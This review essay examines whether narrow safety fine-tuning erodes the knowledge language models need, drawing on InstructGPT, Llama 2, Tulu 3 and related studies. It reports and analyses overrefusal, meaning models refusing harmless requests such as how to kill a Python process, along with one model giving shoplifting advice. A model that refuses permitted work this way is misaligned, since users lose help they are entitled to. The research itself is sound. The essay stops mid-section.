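# Does narrow safety fine-tuning erode the knowledge a model needs for good judgment?

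## The claim and how it can be tested

Developers turn a large language model, a program that continues text, into an assistant by training it further on examples of good behaviour. Some of these examples concern safety. They may pair harmful requests with refusals, or posts and messages with rulings under a written policy. This safety training is often narrow, meaning that every example teaches much the same sort of response. The worry is that a model trained this way may lose some of the ordinary knowledge it needs to tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. It would then refuse harmless requests or misjudge cases near the edge of a rule.

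Here, a model "knows" a fact if training left the fact in a form that some prompt or measurement can bring out. Much of the dispute depends on which prompt or measurement is used.

### How a chat model is made

Most of what a chat model knows comes from pretraining. The developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text becomes more probable given the tokens before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose every training stage is public and which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The larger model took about 47 days for pretraining and its follow-up stages, and about nine days for everything afterwards.

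The product of all this continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might go on to ask for the capital of Germany, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with that. The developer collects prompts with target answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. For a prompt x and a target answer y of n tokens, the loss, which training tries to make small, is

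L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights. This is the negative log-likelihood of the target answer, averaged over its tokens, and *Express Your Doubts* (2025) writes it in the same way. A target token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the least probable parts of an answer pull hardest on the weights. The tokens of the prompt do not count. Nor does anything outside the dataset: the formula has no term for the facts that the model held before, and none for the reason why an answer is the right one.

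The remaining stages work on whole answers. In preference optimization, the developer supplies two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on these pairs, while older methods first train a separate reward model to score answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training raises the expected score. *Select and Improve* (2026) formulates the objective this way.

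Developers usually lower the learning rate, which scales each adjustment of the weights, in later stages of training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports the peak rates used in a rerun of the pipeline behind OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3. They were 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ in the last part of pretraining, 3 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁷ in reinforcement learning. By this measure at least, SFT could disturb the model more than the stages that follow it.

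Safety data for SFT pairs prompts with target answers, as in these two invented examples. A line of refusal data might pair the prompt "How can I kill my business partner and make it look like an accident?" with the target answer "I can't help with hurting someone." In a line of policy data, the prompt might contain a rule, "Remove instructions for making weapons; allow weapons in fiction and games", followed by a post from a forum about the video game Minecraft, "Put two iron ingots above a stick and you have a sword." The target answer is "Allowed."

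The policy example is hard to get right without knowing that Minecraft is a game, but a model can more easily get the refusal example right for a bad reason. It can lower its loss by learning to refuse requests to hurt people, or by learning to refuse requests that contain the word "kill". If the dataset contains only harmful requests, the loss doesn't distinguish between these two rules.

General-purpose SFT is much broader. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs, covering chat, mathematics, precise instruction-following and other topics.

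### The claim as a chain

"Safety training erodes judgment" sounds like one claim. It is at least four, each depending on the one before:

1. Narrow training moves weights that also serve general knowledge.
2. That knowledge falls.
3. The lost part is what the safety rules need.
4. Misjudgments follow.

The claim about weights is hard to doubt when fine-tuning adjusts all of them. But weights can change without the model losing any facts. Experiments are needed to show how far a model can drift, usually measured by KL divergence, before it loses knowledge.

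A fall in general ability after safety or alignment training is called the alignment tax, and OpenAI measured one in its InstructGPT models. Such a fall can have causes other than the safety content. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training an open model, reports that a reinforcement learning stage noticeably degraded coding and instruction-following when it used unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Poor data may explain this damage just as well as the safety content does, because the answers in HH-RLHF were much shorter than those in the other candidate datasets, and the reward model gave negative scores even to the preferred ones. Coding is also a skill rather than factual knowledge about the world, so a decline in it doesn't necessarily show that the model lost such knowledge.

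The claim that the *relevant* knowledge is lost deserves more attention than it gets. A model could forget who won a minor engineering prize in 2010 and still respond appropriately to a question about a Minecraft sword. Even when a model has lost relevant knowledge, it may refuse a request for another reason.

Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken a model's safety, but that is a different question with its own tools, such as *SafeTuneBed* (2025).

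### "How do I kill a Python process?"

Programmers ask this question routinely, and chat models have refused it. Refusing a harmless request is called overrefusal. To recognize that this request is harmless, a model needs to know several things. "Python" next to "process" means the programming language, not the snake. A process is a running program, and "kill" is the ordinary technical word for ending one, as well as the name of the Linux command that does it. A process is not alive and nothing suffers when it stops, though unsaved work may be lost. People who ask are nearly always managing a computer they have the right to manage. The model also needs some grasp of the purpose of a rule against violence, which is to protect people and perhaps animals.

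A slightly different request can require more of the same kind of knowledge. "How do I kill the monitoring process on my school's laptop?" also involves no physical harm, but the right answer depends on what such software does, who installed it and who may remove it. Most borderline requests likewise require a model to know many facts in order to apply a short rule.

Lambert reproduces an early chat model's reply to someone who wanted to kill a Linux process. The model declined to explain how to "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being", but then recommended the tools top, htop, ps and kill, and warned that terminating a process can cause data loss. The model still had the practical knowledge, although the refusal alone would suggest it had lost the fact that processes are not alive. Claude 2.1 answered a similar question about Python with only an apology and a refusal,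 and one can infer almost nothing about the cause from a reply like that.

### Erasure, suppression and non-use

There are three accounts of why a model misjudges such a request after safety training, and they predict different results. Under erasure, the training removed the knowledge. Under suppression, the model keeps the knowledge but does not state it. Under non-use, the model keeps the knowledge but does not use it when deciding to refuse.

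| Account | Benchmark scores | Measurements inside the model | Effect of restoring general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Fall in every format, multiple choice included | The fact is no longer readable from the model's internal activity | Helps where the data teach the lost facts again |
| Suppression | Fall where the model must write an answer; hold up better where it only ranks given options | The fact is still readable | A little helps, even with facts that the data do not contain |
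| Non-use | Hold steady while overrefusal rises | The fact is readable, but altering it leaves the refusal unchanged | Leaves overrefusal as it was, unless the data include harmless requests that sound dangerous |

The predictions about general data are the weakest of these. Mixing general examples into safety training also makes refusals a smaller share of the training data, so overrefusal may drop for a reason unrelated to knowledge. Researchers usually read a fact with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To establish that a refusal doesn't depend on the fact, researchers must alter the model's internal representation of it and check whether the refusal changes. Safety training may also change a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. *EvalSafetyGap*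 (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, classifies this idea as an unsettled hypothesis about particular models and interventions.

The accounts can be true of different facts in the same model. A developer may also consider a refusal correct. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), who introduced the test suite *XSTest*, point out that a developer may choose to refuse requests about violence in fiction because people can easily disguise a real request by adding "in a novel". In that case, the developer has decided to accept that the model will also refuse honest novelists.

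The same work contains evidence against erasure. Röttger and colleagues tested Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 250 harmless prompts, once with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message, which in this case heavily stressed safety) and once without. The model fully refused 38% of the prompts with these instructions and 14% without them. The weights were identical in both runs, so erasure cannot account for the 24-point difference.

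Individual replies show the same pattern. The model explained how to blow up a balloon when it had no safety instructions, but called the question "not meaningful" when it had them. When asked about ways to kill time at an airport, it first declined to promote harmful activities, then listed ways to pass the time.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the failures to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts too strongly to words such as "killing" and gives too little weight to the rest of the sentence. They suspect that such words seldom appeared in harmless contexts in Llama 2's safety data, but they could not check because Meta had not published it. Lexical overfitting is a form of non-use, and it fits the airport reply well. It less clearly explains the 14% of prompts that the model refused even without the instructions, where some erasure remains possible. The models also date from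 2023, and Lambert observes that such refusals have since become less prominent.

### What the benchmarks measure

XSTest comes closest to measuring misjudgment. Its 250 harmless prompts fall into ten types of 25, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violent acts in video games and questions about history. Another 200 prompts are harmful counterparts made with the smallest possible edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The counterparts are necessary because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in the same study fully refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts, but it also complied with most of the harmful ones, so its low refusal rate doesn't show good judgment. XSTest also measures only whether the model refuses. Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt at an answer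 as compliance, however inaccurate, so a model could lose the knowledge of how to stop a process, make up a command and still pass.

MMLU measures academic and professional knowledge. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. They counted as a model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability. A model cannot refuse under this scoring, so the test is a fair way to distinguish erased knowledge from suppressed knowledge.

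SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer and no options to choose from. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) graded replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% of the questions correctly and did not attempt 75.3%. GPT-4o mini answered 8.6% correctly, but it attempted nearly every question and answered 90.5% of all questions incorrectly. Of the questions each attempted, Haiku answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-4o mini 8.7%. Safety training that made a model more reluctant to answer would therefore lower its SimpleQA score even if the model had lost no knowledge. Measuring accuracy on attempted questions only partly corrects for this, because a cautious model presumably skips the harder ones.

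For common sense, researchers often use HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely of four continuations of an everyday scene. In one example from *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a woman chases a dog outdoors to bathe it, and in the right ending the dog gets wet and runs off again. People score 95.6%. It is doubtful that the score measures common sense. When Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, deleted the scene or replaced it with filler Latin, about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. The models could often find the right ending because the wrong ones, which an early language model had written, were clumsy or absurd. A steady HellaSwag score after safety training is therefore weak evidence that common sense survived. A small fall is also ambiguous. Chizhov and colleagues flagged 4.7% of the questions for ethical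 concerns, including some about weapons or drugs, and a model might lose points on these by refusing if the test requires a written answer.

None of these tests measures whether a model knows the particular facts needed to judge a borderline request. A model that lost fifty of the facts required by MMLU's 14,079 test questions would drop by less than 0.4 percentage points, much less than a change in prompt wording can cause. SimpleQA's design almost guarantees that it excludes the relevant facts. Its question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, and "Is a computer process alive?" would not have passed that filter. HellaSwag covers everyday life, but a model can do well on it while ignoring the scene described. XSTest contains the right kind of requests but doesn't test knowledge of the facts behind them.

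A more direct test would give the same model, before and after safety training, both the request and the plain questions behind it. Suppose the safety-trained model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. If it also gets wrong what a process is, having got it right before the training, that favours erasure. If it declines to say what a process is, that favours suppression. If it explains correctly what a process is but still refuses the request, that favours non-use. The comparison with the earlier model is essential because a model can fail to apply knowledge it has even without safety training. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3, which had no safety training, could recite the order of operations in arithmetic but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

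## InstructGPT: the first measured loss and the first use of replay

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked for an alignment tax in models built at the AI company Anthropic. They used a mild intervention, placing a prompt of about 4,600 words before each test question. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations with an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. Small models wrote worse Python code with this prompt, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, models of all sizes lost a little accuracy, though the formatting of the test affected accuracy far more than the prompt did.

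A prompt doesn't change the weights, so none of these losses can come from erased knowledge. Askell and colleagues also trained the prompt's effect into the weights, and the resulting model also showed the small loss on Lambada. They warned that stronger interventions might cause larger losses.

### What InstructGPT lost

Three months later, OpenAI researchers reported a stronger intervention with a larger loss of performance. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 in three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, to follow users' instructions. About 40 contractors wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts for SFT and ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model to predict the contractors' preferences, and then used the reward model to guide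 reinforcement learning. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its last stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the model.

People liked the result much better than GPT-3, but several benchmark scores fell. The table shows the largest model's scores when the prompt included a few worked examples. The last column is for a version that was also trained on pretraining text.

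| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passages that require counting or comparing) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
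| WSC (who a pronoun refers to) | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |

The SFT-only model was trained on the contractors' answers for 16 passes. Reinforcement learning started from a separate version, trained on them for two passes with 10% pretraining data mixed in, so the columns are not quite successive stages.

SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC supply the passage that contains the answer, so they test reading more than memory. They also score the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. For example, one DROP question asks which age group in a city was the second largest, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that replied "The age group from 25 to 44 had the second most people" would be right but would get less than half the credit. Training on the preferences of people who like full answers could lower these scores just by changing the model's style, so the lower scores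 in the table don't show that the model forgot facts.

On DROP without worked examples, the SFT-only model scored 15.8 against GPT-3's 27.5, but the gap disappeared with four examples in the prompt. Four examples can show a model what sort of answer to give, but they are unlikely to teach it to read and count again, so SFT had probably not erased the skill. The losses after reinforcement learning are harder to attribute to answer format, because they persisted when the prompt contained examples.

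HellaSwag and WSC come closer to testing common sense. A WSC question might ask who "she" is in "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry", which requires knowing why people give each other food. The WSC score fell 14 points, but the test has only 104 questions, so the difference was 15 questions. Without worked examples, it was six.

However, scores rose on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative went from 25% to 75% after RLHF.

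The training also had little to do with refusals. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when they collected training data, and left the refusal of harmful requests to later work. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave advice. The data were broad, with prompts that included story writing, brainstorming, summaries and questions. InstructGPT is relevant to narrow safety training because it shows that a model can get worse at some tasks while people judge it a better assistant, but it doesn't establish how large a loss from narrow safety training would be or what would cause it.

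One error that Ouyang and colleagues describe is arguably a misjudgment, though not about safety. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that no accurate prediction was possible, then listed the pumpkin's complete destruction among the likely outcomes. GPT-3 had answered that pumpkins are strong magnets. The researchers suspect that InstructGPT hedged because they had instructed contractors to reward humility. InstructGPT's answer showed more of the relevant knowledge than GPT-3's, but training had made the model less likely to commit to a prediction.

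### Mixing pretraining text back in

To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to what reinforcement learning maximizes:

objective(φ) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(z) ]

Here φ stands for the weights of the model in training. The first E is an average over customers' prompts x and the model's own responses y, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for a response. The model in training gives response y to prompt x with probability π_RL(y | x), and the supervised model it started from gives that response with probability π_SFT(y | x).

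The penalty for drifting is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for a response to the old model's. If the new model makes a response twice as probable as the old one did, the logarithm is 0.69, and with the β used, 0.02, the penalty is about 0.014. Averaged over the new model's responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities are from the old one's.

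The last term is added to the ordinary RLHF objective. It averages log π_RL(z) over passages z drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, and it is higher when the model assigns those passages higher probability. The model therefore continues its original pretraining task alongside the new one. The term's weight, γ, was 27.8, and setting it to zero gives ordinary RLHF. The version with the extra term is called PPO-ptx, and OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT.

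This mixing of earlier training data into new training is called replay. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for each response in reinforcement learning. With four, the model often became steadily worse at predicting pretraining text. The added examples doubled the training time, but training the largest model this way still took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.

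With worked examples in the prompt, replay brought SQuADv2 back to GPT-3's level and raised QuAC and HellaSwag above it. Translation remained about three points below GPT-3, and DROP about two. Recovery was weaker without examples. SQuADv2 reached 59.9, compared with GPT-3's 64.3, and DROP rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, far below GPT-3's 27.5. The SFT-only model had scored about the same on DROP, so replay may have done little to reverse any change SFT had made to the form of the answers. Replay also slowed the decline without fully stopping it. When the researchers trained the smallest model (1.3 billion parameters) for twice as long, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and drifted slightly below.

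The contractors liked the models about as much with replay as without it, but the models were less truthful with it. On TruthfulQA, 69% of the largest model's answers were both true and informative with replay, compared with 75% without it. For the smallest model, the figures were 29% and 52%. Ouyang and colleagues warned that replay can make bad behaviour more likely if the pretraining data contain it, and internet text repeats many misconceptions. This is a drawback of using replay to protect a model's knowledge.

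The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty, which is simpler because it requires no pretraining data. On the smallest model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference, they raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value. The SQuADv2 and DROP scores did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. On the same model, setting γ to 20 or more restored both scores.

The formula suggests why. The KL penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, and more than 96% of the data were in English. It therefore barely constrains how the model handles French, but it directly penalises the changes in behaviour that earn a higher reward. The pretraining term covers a wide variety of text and leaves the model comparatively free to change how it answers customers.

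### Anthropic's larger models gained

A month after OpenAI's paper, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that alignment training need not reduce a model's capabilities if the model is large enough. The researchers applied RLHF to seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They did not replay pretraining text, and they set the KL penalty so low that they thought it might be unnecessary. Average accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, fell sharply for the small models. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and stayed level when it did.

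The exception among the larger models was TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. This exception is more interesting than the average makes it seem, because erasure should damage factual recall first. But TriviaQA, like SimpleQA, requires a written answer, so a change of style could also lower the score.

Size cannot fully explain the good results. OpenAI's largest model was more than three times the size of Anthropic's, and without replay its HellaSwag score fell. The tests also differed, since Anthropic's seven included neither translation nor the reading tests on which InstructGPT lost most. Bai and colleagues mention two other complications. They listed the answer options in their multiple-choice questions, which helps large models and hurts small ones. Nearly all their human comparisons also involved responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so the feedback may have suited large models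 better.

Unlike OpenAI, this group trained for harmlessness. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the worse of two replies, and the model was trained to avoid such replies. Early in the project, many models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues explain this by how the models were trained, without assuming any loss of knowledge. A model can score very well on harmful prompts by saying that it can't answer, which is easier to learn than being helpful. The data also contained many examples of what not to say but little about what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request would look like. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem. The benchmark results came from different models, so the gains do not prove that these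 early models had kept their knowledge.

Their reward models provide better evidence against erasure. Each model had to pick the better of two responses, so guessing would be right half the time. Models trained only on harmlessness comparisons scored significantly below 50% when judging helpfulness. A model that had only forgotten what people find helpful should score near 50%. To score much lower, it must consistently favour the less helpful response, which means it has learned a rule that gives the wrong answer outside its training data. Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons largely avoided this, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions.

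### Averaging the weights before and after

Replay requires the pretraining data, which developers often keep private. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared replay with remedies that don't need that data. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on chatbot conversations and then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The model produced several responses to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, then repeated the cycle. This method is closer to SFT than OpenAI's was, although the model learned from its own responses and the data still covered much more than refusals.

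As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores declined steadily. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and fell later, so whether a developer saw a gain or a loss depended on when training stopped.

Lin and colleagues tried stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, LoRA (which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed) and penalizing changes to the model's output probabilities. All of these reduced the tax, and all of them gave up some reward. The best trade-off nearly everywhere came from simple arithmetic on the finished models:

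θ_avg = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ

where θ₀ is the set of weights before RLHF, θ the set after it, and α a number between 0 and 1. Each weight in the new model is a weighted average of its old and new values. The method needs no further training, and a developer can try several values of α afterwards. The researchers recommend 0.2, which in this formula gives the RLHF weights one fifth of the say.

Lin and colleagues propose that averaging two networks works because the two models rely on partly different features of the text, which gives the averaged model more features to use where the tasks overlap. They expected the most overlap in the early layers, which handle basic properties of words. Averaging only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, which supports the idea.

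They then chose a separate α for each third of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, an existing chat model trained with DPO, this raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and the common-sense score only slightly, from 66.3 to 66.6. The model's win rate against GPT-4 also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tax remained.

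Replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. The researchers who ran the comparison think this is probably because the replayed text was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to replay because it stopped at a ratio of four to one. At that ratio, OpenAI's models had often kept getting worse at predicting pretraining text, and OpenAI had settled on eight to one. Later researchers also applied replay to safety data.

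## Safety-tuned Llama models: overrefusal when refusals are a small part of the data

OpenAI protected InstructGPT's abilities by adding pretraining text during reinforcement learning. A simpler precaution is to mix the refusals into a much larger set of ordinary instructions. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of refusals in such a mixture. The models began refusing many harmless prompts, but their benchmark scores barely changed, which is some evidence against the claim that overrefusal comes from lost knowledge.

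The researchers took 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions with answers, and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, which made up at most 9% of the data. The safety examples began as questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. GPT-3.5 turned each question into an instruction, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", and wrote a safe reply, usually a refusal. The researchers then fine-tuned three open models with LoRA. They report mainly on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the other two behaved much like it.

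With no safety examples, LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. The first 100 examples began to reduce harmfulness, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same safety data on Llama 2 7B. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4, the model's responses to 700 harmful prompts averaged 2.37 without safety examples, 0.95 with 250 and 0.64 with 500. Doubling the number of examples to 1,000 lowered the average only to 0.57.

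The general scores of Bianchi and colleagues were as follows:

| Safety examples added | BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | OpenBookQA (elementary science) | PIQA (everyday physical know-how) | AlpacaEval (share of answers preferred to an older OpenAI model's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
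| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

The model in the top row had the same general training, so the differences reflect only the safety examples. Overrefusal grew over the same range. The model with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest.

Like MMLU, BoolQ, OpenBookQA and PIQA don't allow refusals, so erased knowledge should lower scores on them, but there was no sign of this. BoolQ supplies the relevant passage, so it is a weak test of memory, but PIQA tests knowledge of how to do things with ordinary objects, which is fairly close to what a question about killing weeds requires. The training also had limited capacity to erase knowledge, because LoRA, with the settings used, trained only about two million parameters, compared with nearly seven billion in the model.

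In the same work, a LLaMA model trained only on Alpaca, without any safety training, could make a sensible judgment that had no influence on whether it followed an instruction. When the researchers asked it whether violence against women was a migrants' issue, it disagreed. When they instructed it to write a reason why violence against women was a migrants' issue, it complied.

### Safety data at Meta's scale

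*Llama 2* (2023) reports a larger experiment, in which Meta's researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. As they added safety data, the average helpfulness score from a reward model stayed level and the safety score rose sharply. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of the prompts in the helpfulness tests. It wrongly refused a far larger share of 210 borderline prompts that the researchers had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

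One example of the change is a prompt that asks what "sex in a pan" tastes like. The dish is a layered chocolate pudding, and the word "taste" strongly suggests that the question is about food. With no safety data, the model described it as a spicy Thai dish of fish or meat. With 10% of the safety data, it described a sexual activity. With 25%, it replied that the taste depends on the ingredients and the cooking method, then warned that sexual activity must be consensual. With 50%, it refused.

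The model apparently never knew what the pudding was, so safety training can't have erased that fact. But it had understood that the question was about food, and its reply at 25% still mentions ingredients. Safety data changed which reading of the question the model answered. Meta's safety reward model may have had the same problem, since it scored the harmless reply about a Thai dish at 0.53 and the final reply, which warned against sexual activity with pans, at 0.92.

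### Taking the safety data out

*Tulu 3* (2024) is an openly published recipe for training Llama 3.1 after pretraining. Its supervised fine-tuning mixture has about 939,000 examples, of which about 111,000 (12%) concern safety or other requests that a model should not simply fulfil. The developers trained the 8-billion-parameter model once with these examples and once without them.

Without the safety data, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. MMLU went from 62.1 to 62.0, and PopQA, a test of short factual questions with written answers, went from 29.3 to 29.5. The mathematics score rose by about a point and the coding score fell by nearly two. Over the eleven tests other than safety, the model averaged 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it, so this comparison shows no alignment tax.

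A model loses points on PopQA, as on SimpleQA, for withholding facts it knows. In a mixture this broad, safety data seems to have neither erased nor suppressed the facts PopQA covers. However, the comparison involves only one training run on each side, and the removed data included harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. It therefore tests a well-designed safety set, which is less harmful to the model than refusals alone.

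### Why refusal spreads

If the knowledge survives, something else must carry refusal from harmful prompts to harmless ones. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, look for it in the arithmetic of training. Suppose the model takes one training step on prompt x with target answer y. The effect on its answer to a different prompt, x′, is approximately

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

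The left side is the change in the log-probabilities of the possible first tokens of the answer to x′. The researchers consider only the first token because it largely determines whether the model refuses. On the right, η is the learning rate, G describes how the loss on the training example pushes the model's raw score for each token, and A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probability.

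K determines how much adjusting the model's answer to one prompt changes its answer to the other. It is the sum, over all weights, of each weight's effect on the scores for x multiplied by its effect on the scores for x′. K is large when the same weights move both answers in the same direction. Two prompts are similar in this sense when K is large, whatever they mean to a person.

A toy case makes the size of the effect clearer. Let the model have only two first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful answer, and let K be a single number k for each pair of prompts. The formula then says that a step on a harmful prompt raises the log-odds of refusing x′ by 2ηk(1 − p), where p is the current probability of refusing the harmful prompt. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying.) Choose the learning rate so that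 2ηk is 1 for the harmful prompt itself, and suppose that it is 0.75 for a look-alike and 0.1 for an unrelated question. With these invented values, the refusal probabilities develop like this:

| Prompt | 2ηk | Before training | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill my neighbour? (the training prompt) | 1 | 20% | 36% | 89% |
| How do I kill the weeds in my garden? | 0.75 | 5% | 9% | 41% |
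| How does a hurricane form? | 0.1 | 5% | 5% | 7% |

Nothing in this calculation removes a fact about weeds. The model refuses the gardener because no training example has pushed the other way.

To test whether real models behave this way, Lu and colleagues used Bianchi and colleagues' recipe to fine-tune three newer models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals. The refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose above 20%. They then estimated the similarity K between 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. K was high between harmful prompts and look-alikes and stayed roughly level throughout training, so safety training had not created the similarity. Lu and colleagues attribute it to pretraining, which would mean that the weakness behind overrefusal existed before safety training.

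Their estimate of K is rough, since they computed it only for the most probable tokens and for part of the network. One of their measurements also complicates the explanation, because look-alikes were more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to each other. If the explanation is right, the 20,000 helpful examples should have pulled the look-alikes strongly towards helpful answers.

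A likely reason the refusals outweigh the helpful answers is that nearly all refusals begin with the same few words, so their effects on the first token add up, while helpful answers begin in thousands of ways. Kim and Kim (2026) provide evidence for this in *Refuse without Refusal*. They trained models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the wording of the replies to the harmful requests. When each reply opened with a stock refusal and then explained the danger, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts. When the replies contained only the explanation, it complied with 71%. In two separate tests, both versions complied with at most 6% of harmful requests.

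Compliance with harmless prompts fell to 44% even when every explanation opened with "Thank you for asking!" rather than a refusal. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 different ones raised compliance from 39% to 55%. A model can easily learn to associate a repeated opening with whatever the harmful requests have in common, including single words.

Kim and Kim also tested the link to single words, by adding the refusal only to replies to requests that contained a chosen word. Compliance with harmless prompts containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72% in the model trained with that word, but stayed at 88% or above in four models trained with other words. For "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in every model trained with another word, so only six points of the drop can be due to "money" itself. Each percentage is based on 50 prompts, so six points is a difference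 of three answers.

The similarity account also explains a side result from Bianchi and colleagues. Models trained to refuse harmful questions were more likely to obey harmful instructions than models trained to refuse harmful instructions. The topics were the same and only the grammatical form differed, so refusal depended to some extent on the form of the training prompts as well as their content.

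### Separating harmful prompts from look-alikes

If similarity causes the spread, reducing the similarity before safety training should help. Lu and colleagues first added a short stage of contrastive learning, using 500 harmful prompts and the 250 harmless ones from XSTest. Each prompt's internal representation is the list of numbers it produces at a middle layer of the network. The training makes the representations of two prompts of the same kind more similar, and those of a harmful prompt and a harmless look-alike less similar. It concentrates on the pairs furthest from where they should be and leaves all later layers fixed. This stage took under a minute, compared with about 20 minutes for the safety training that followed.

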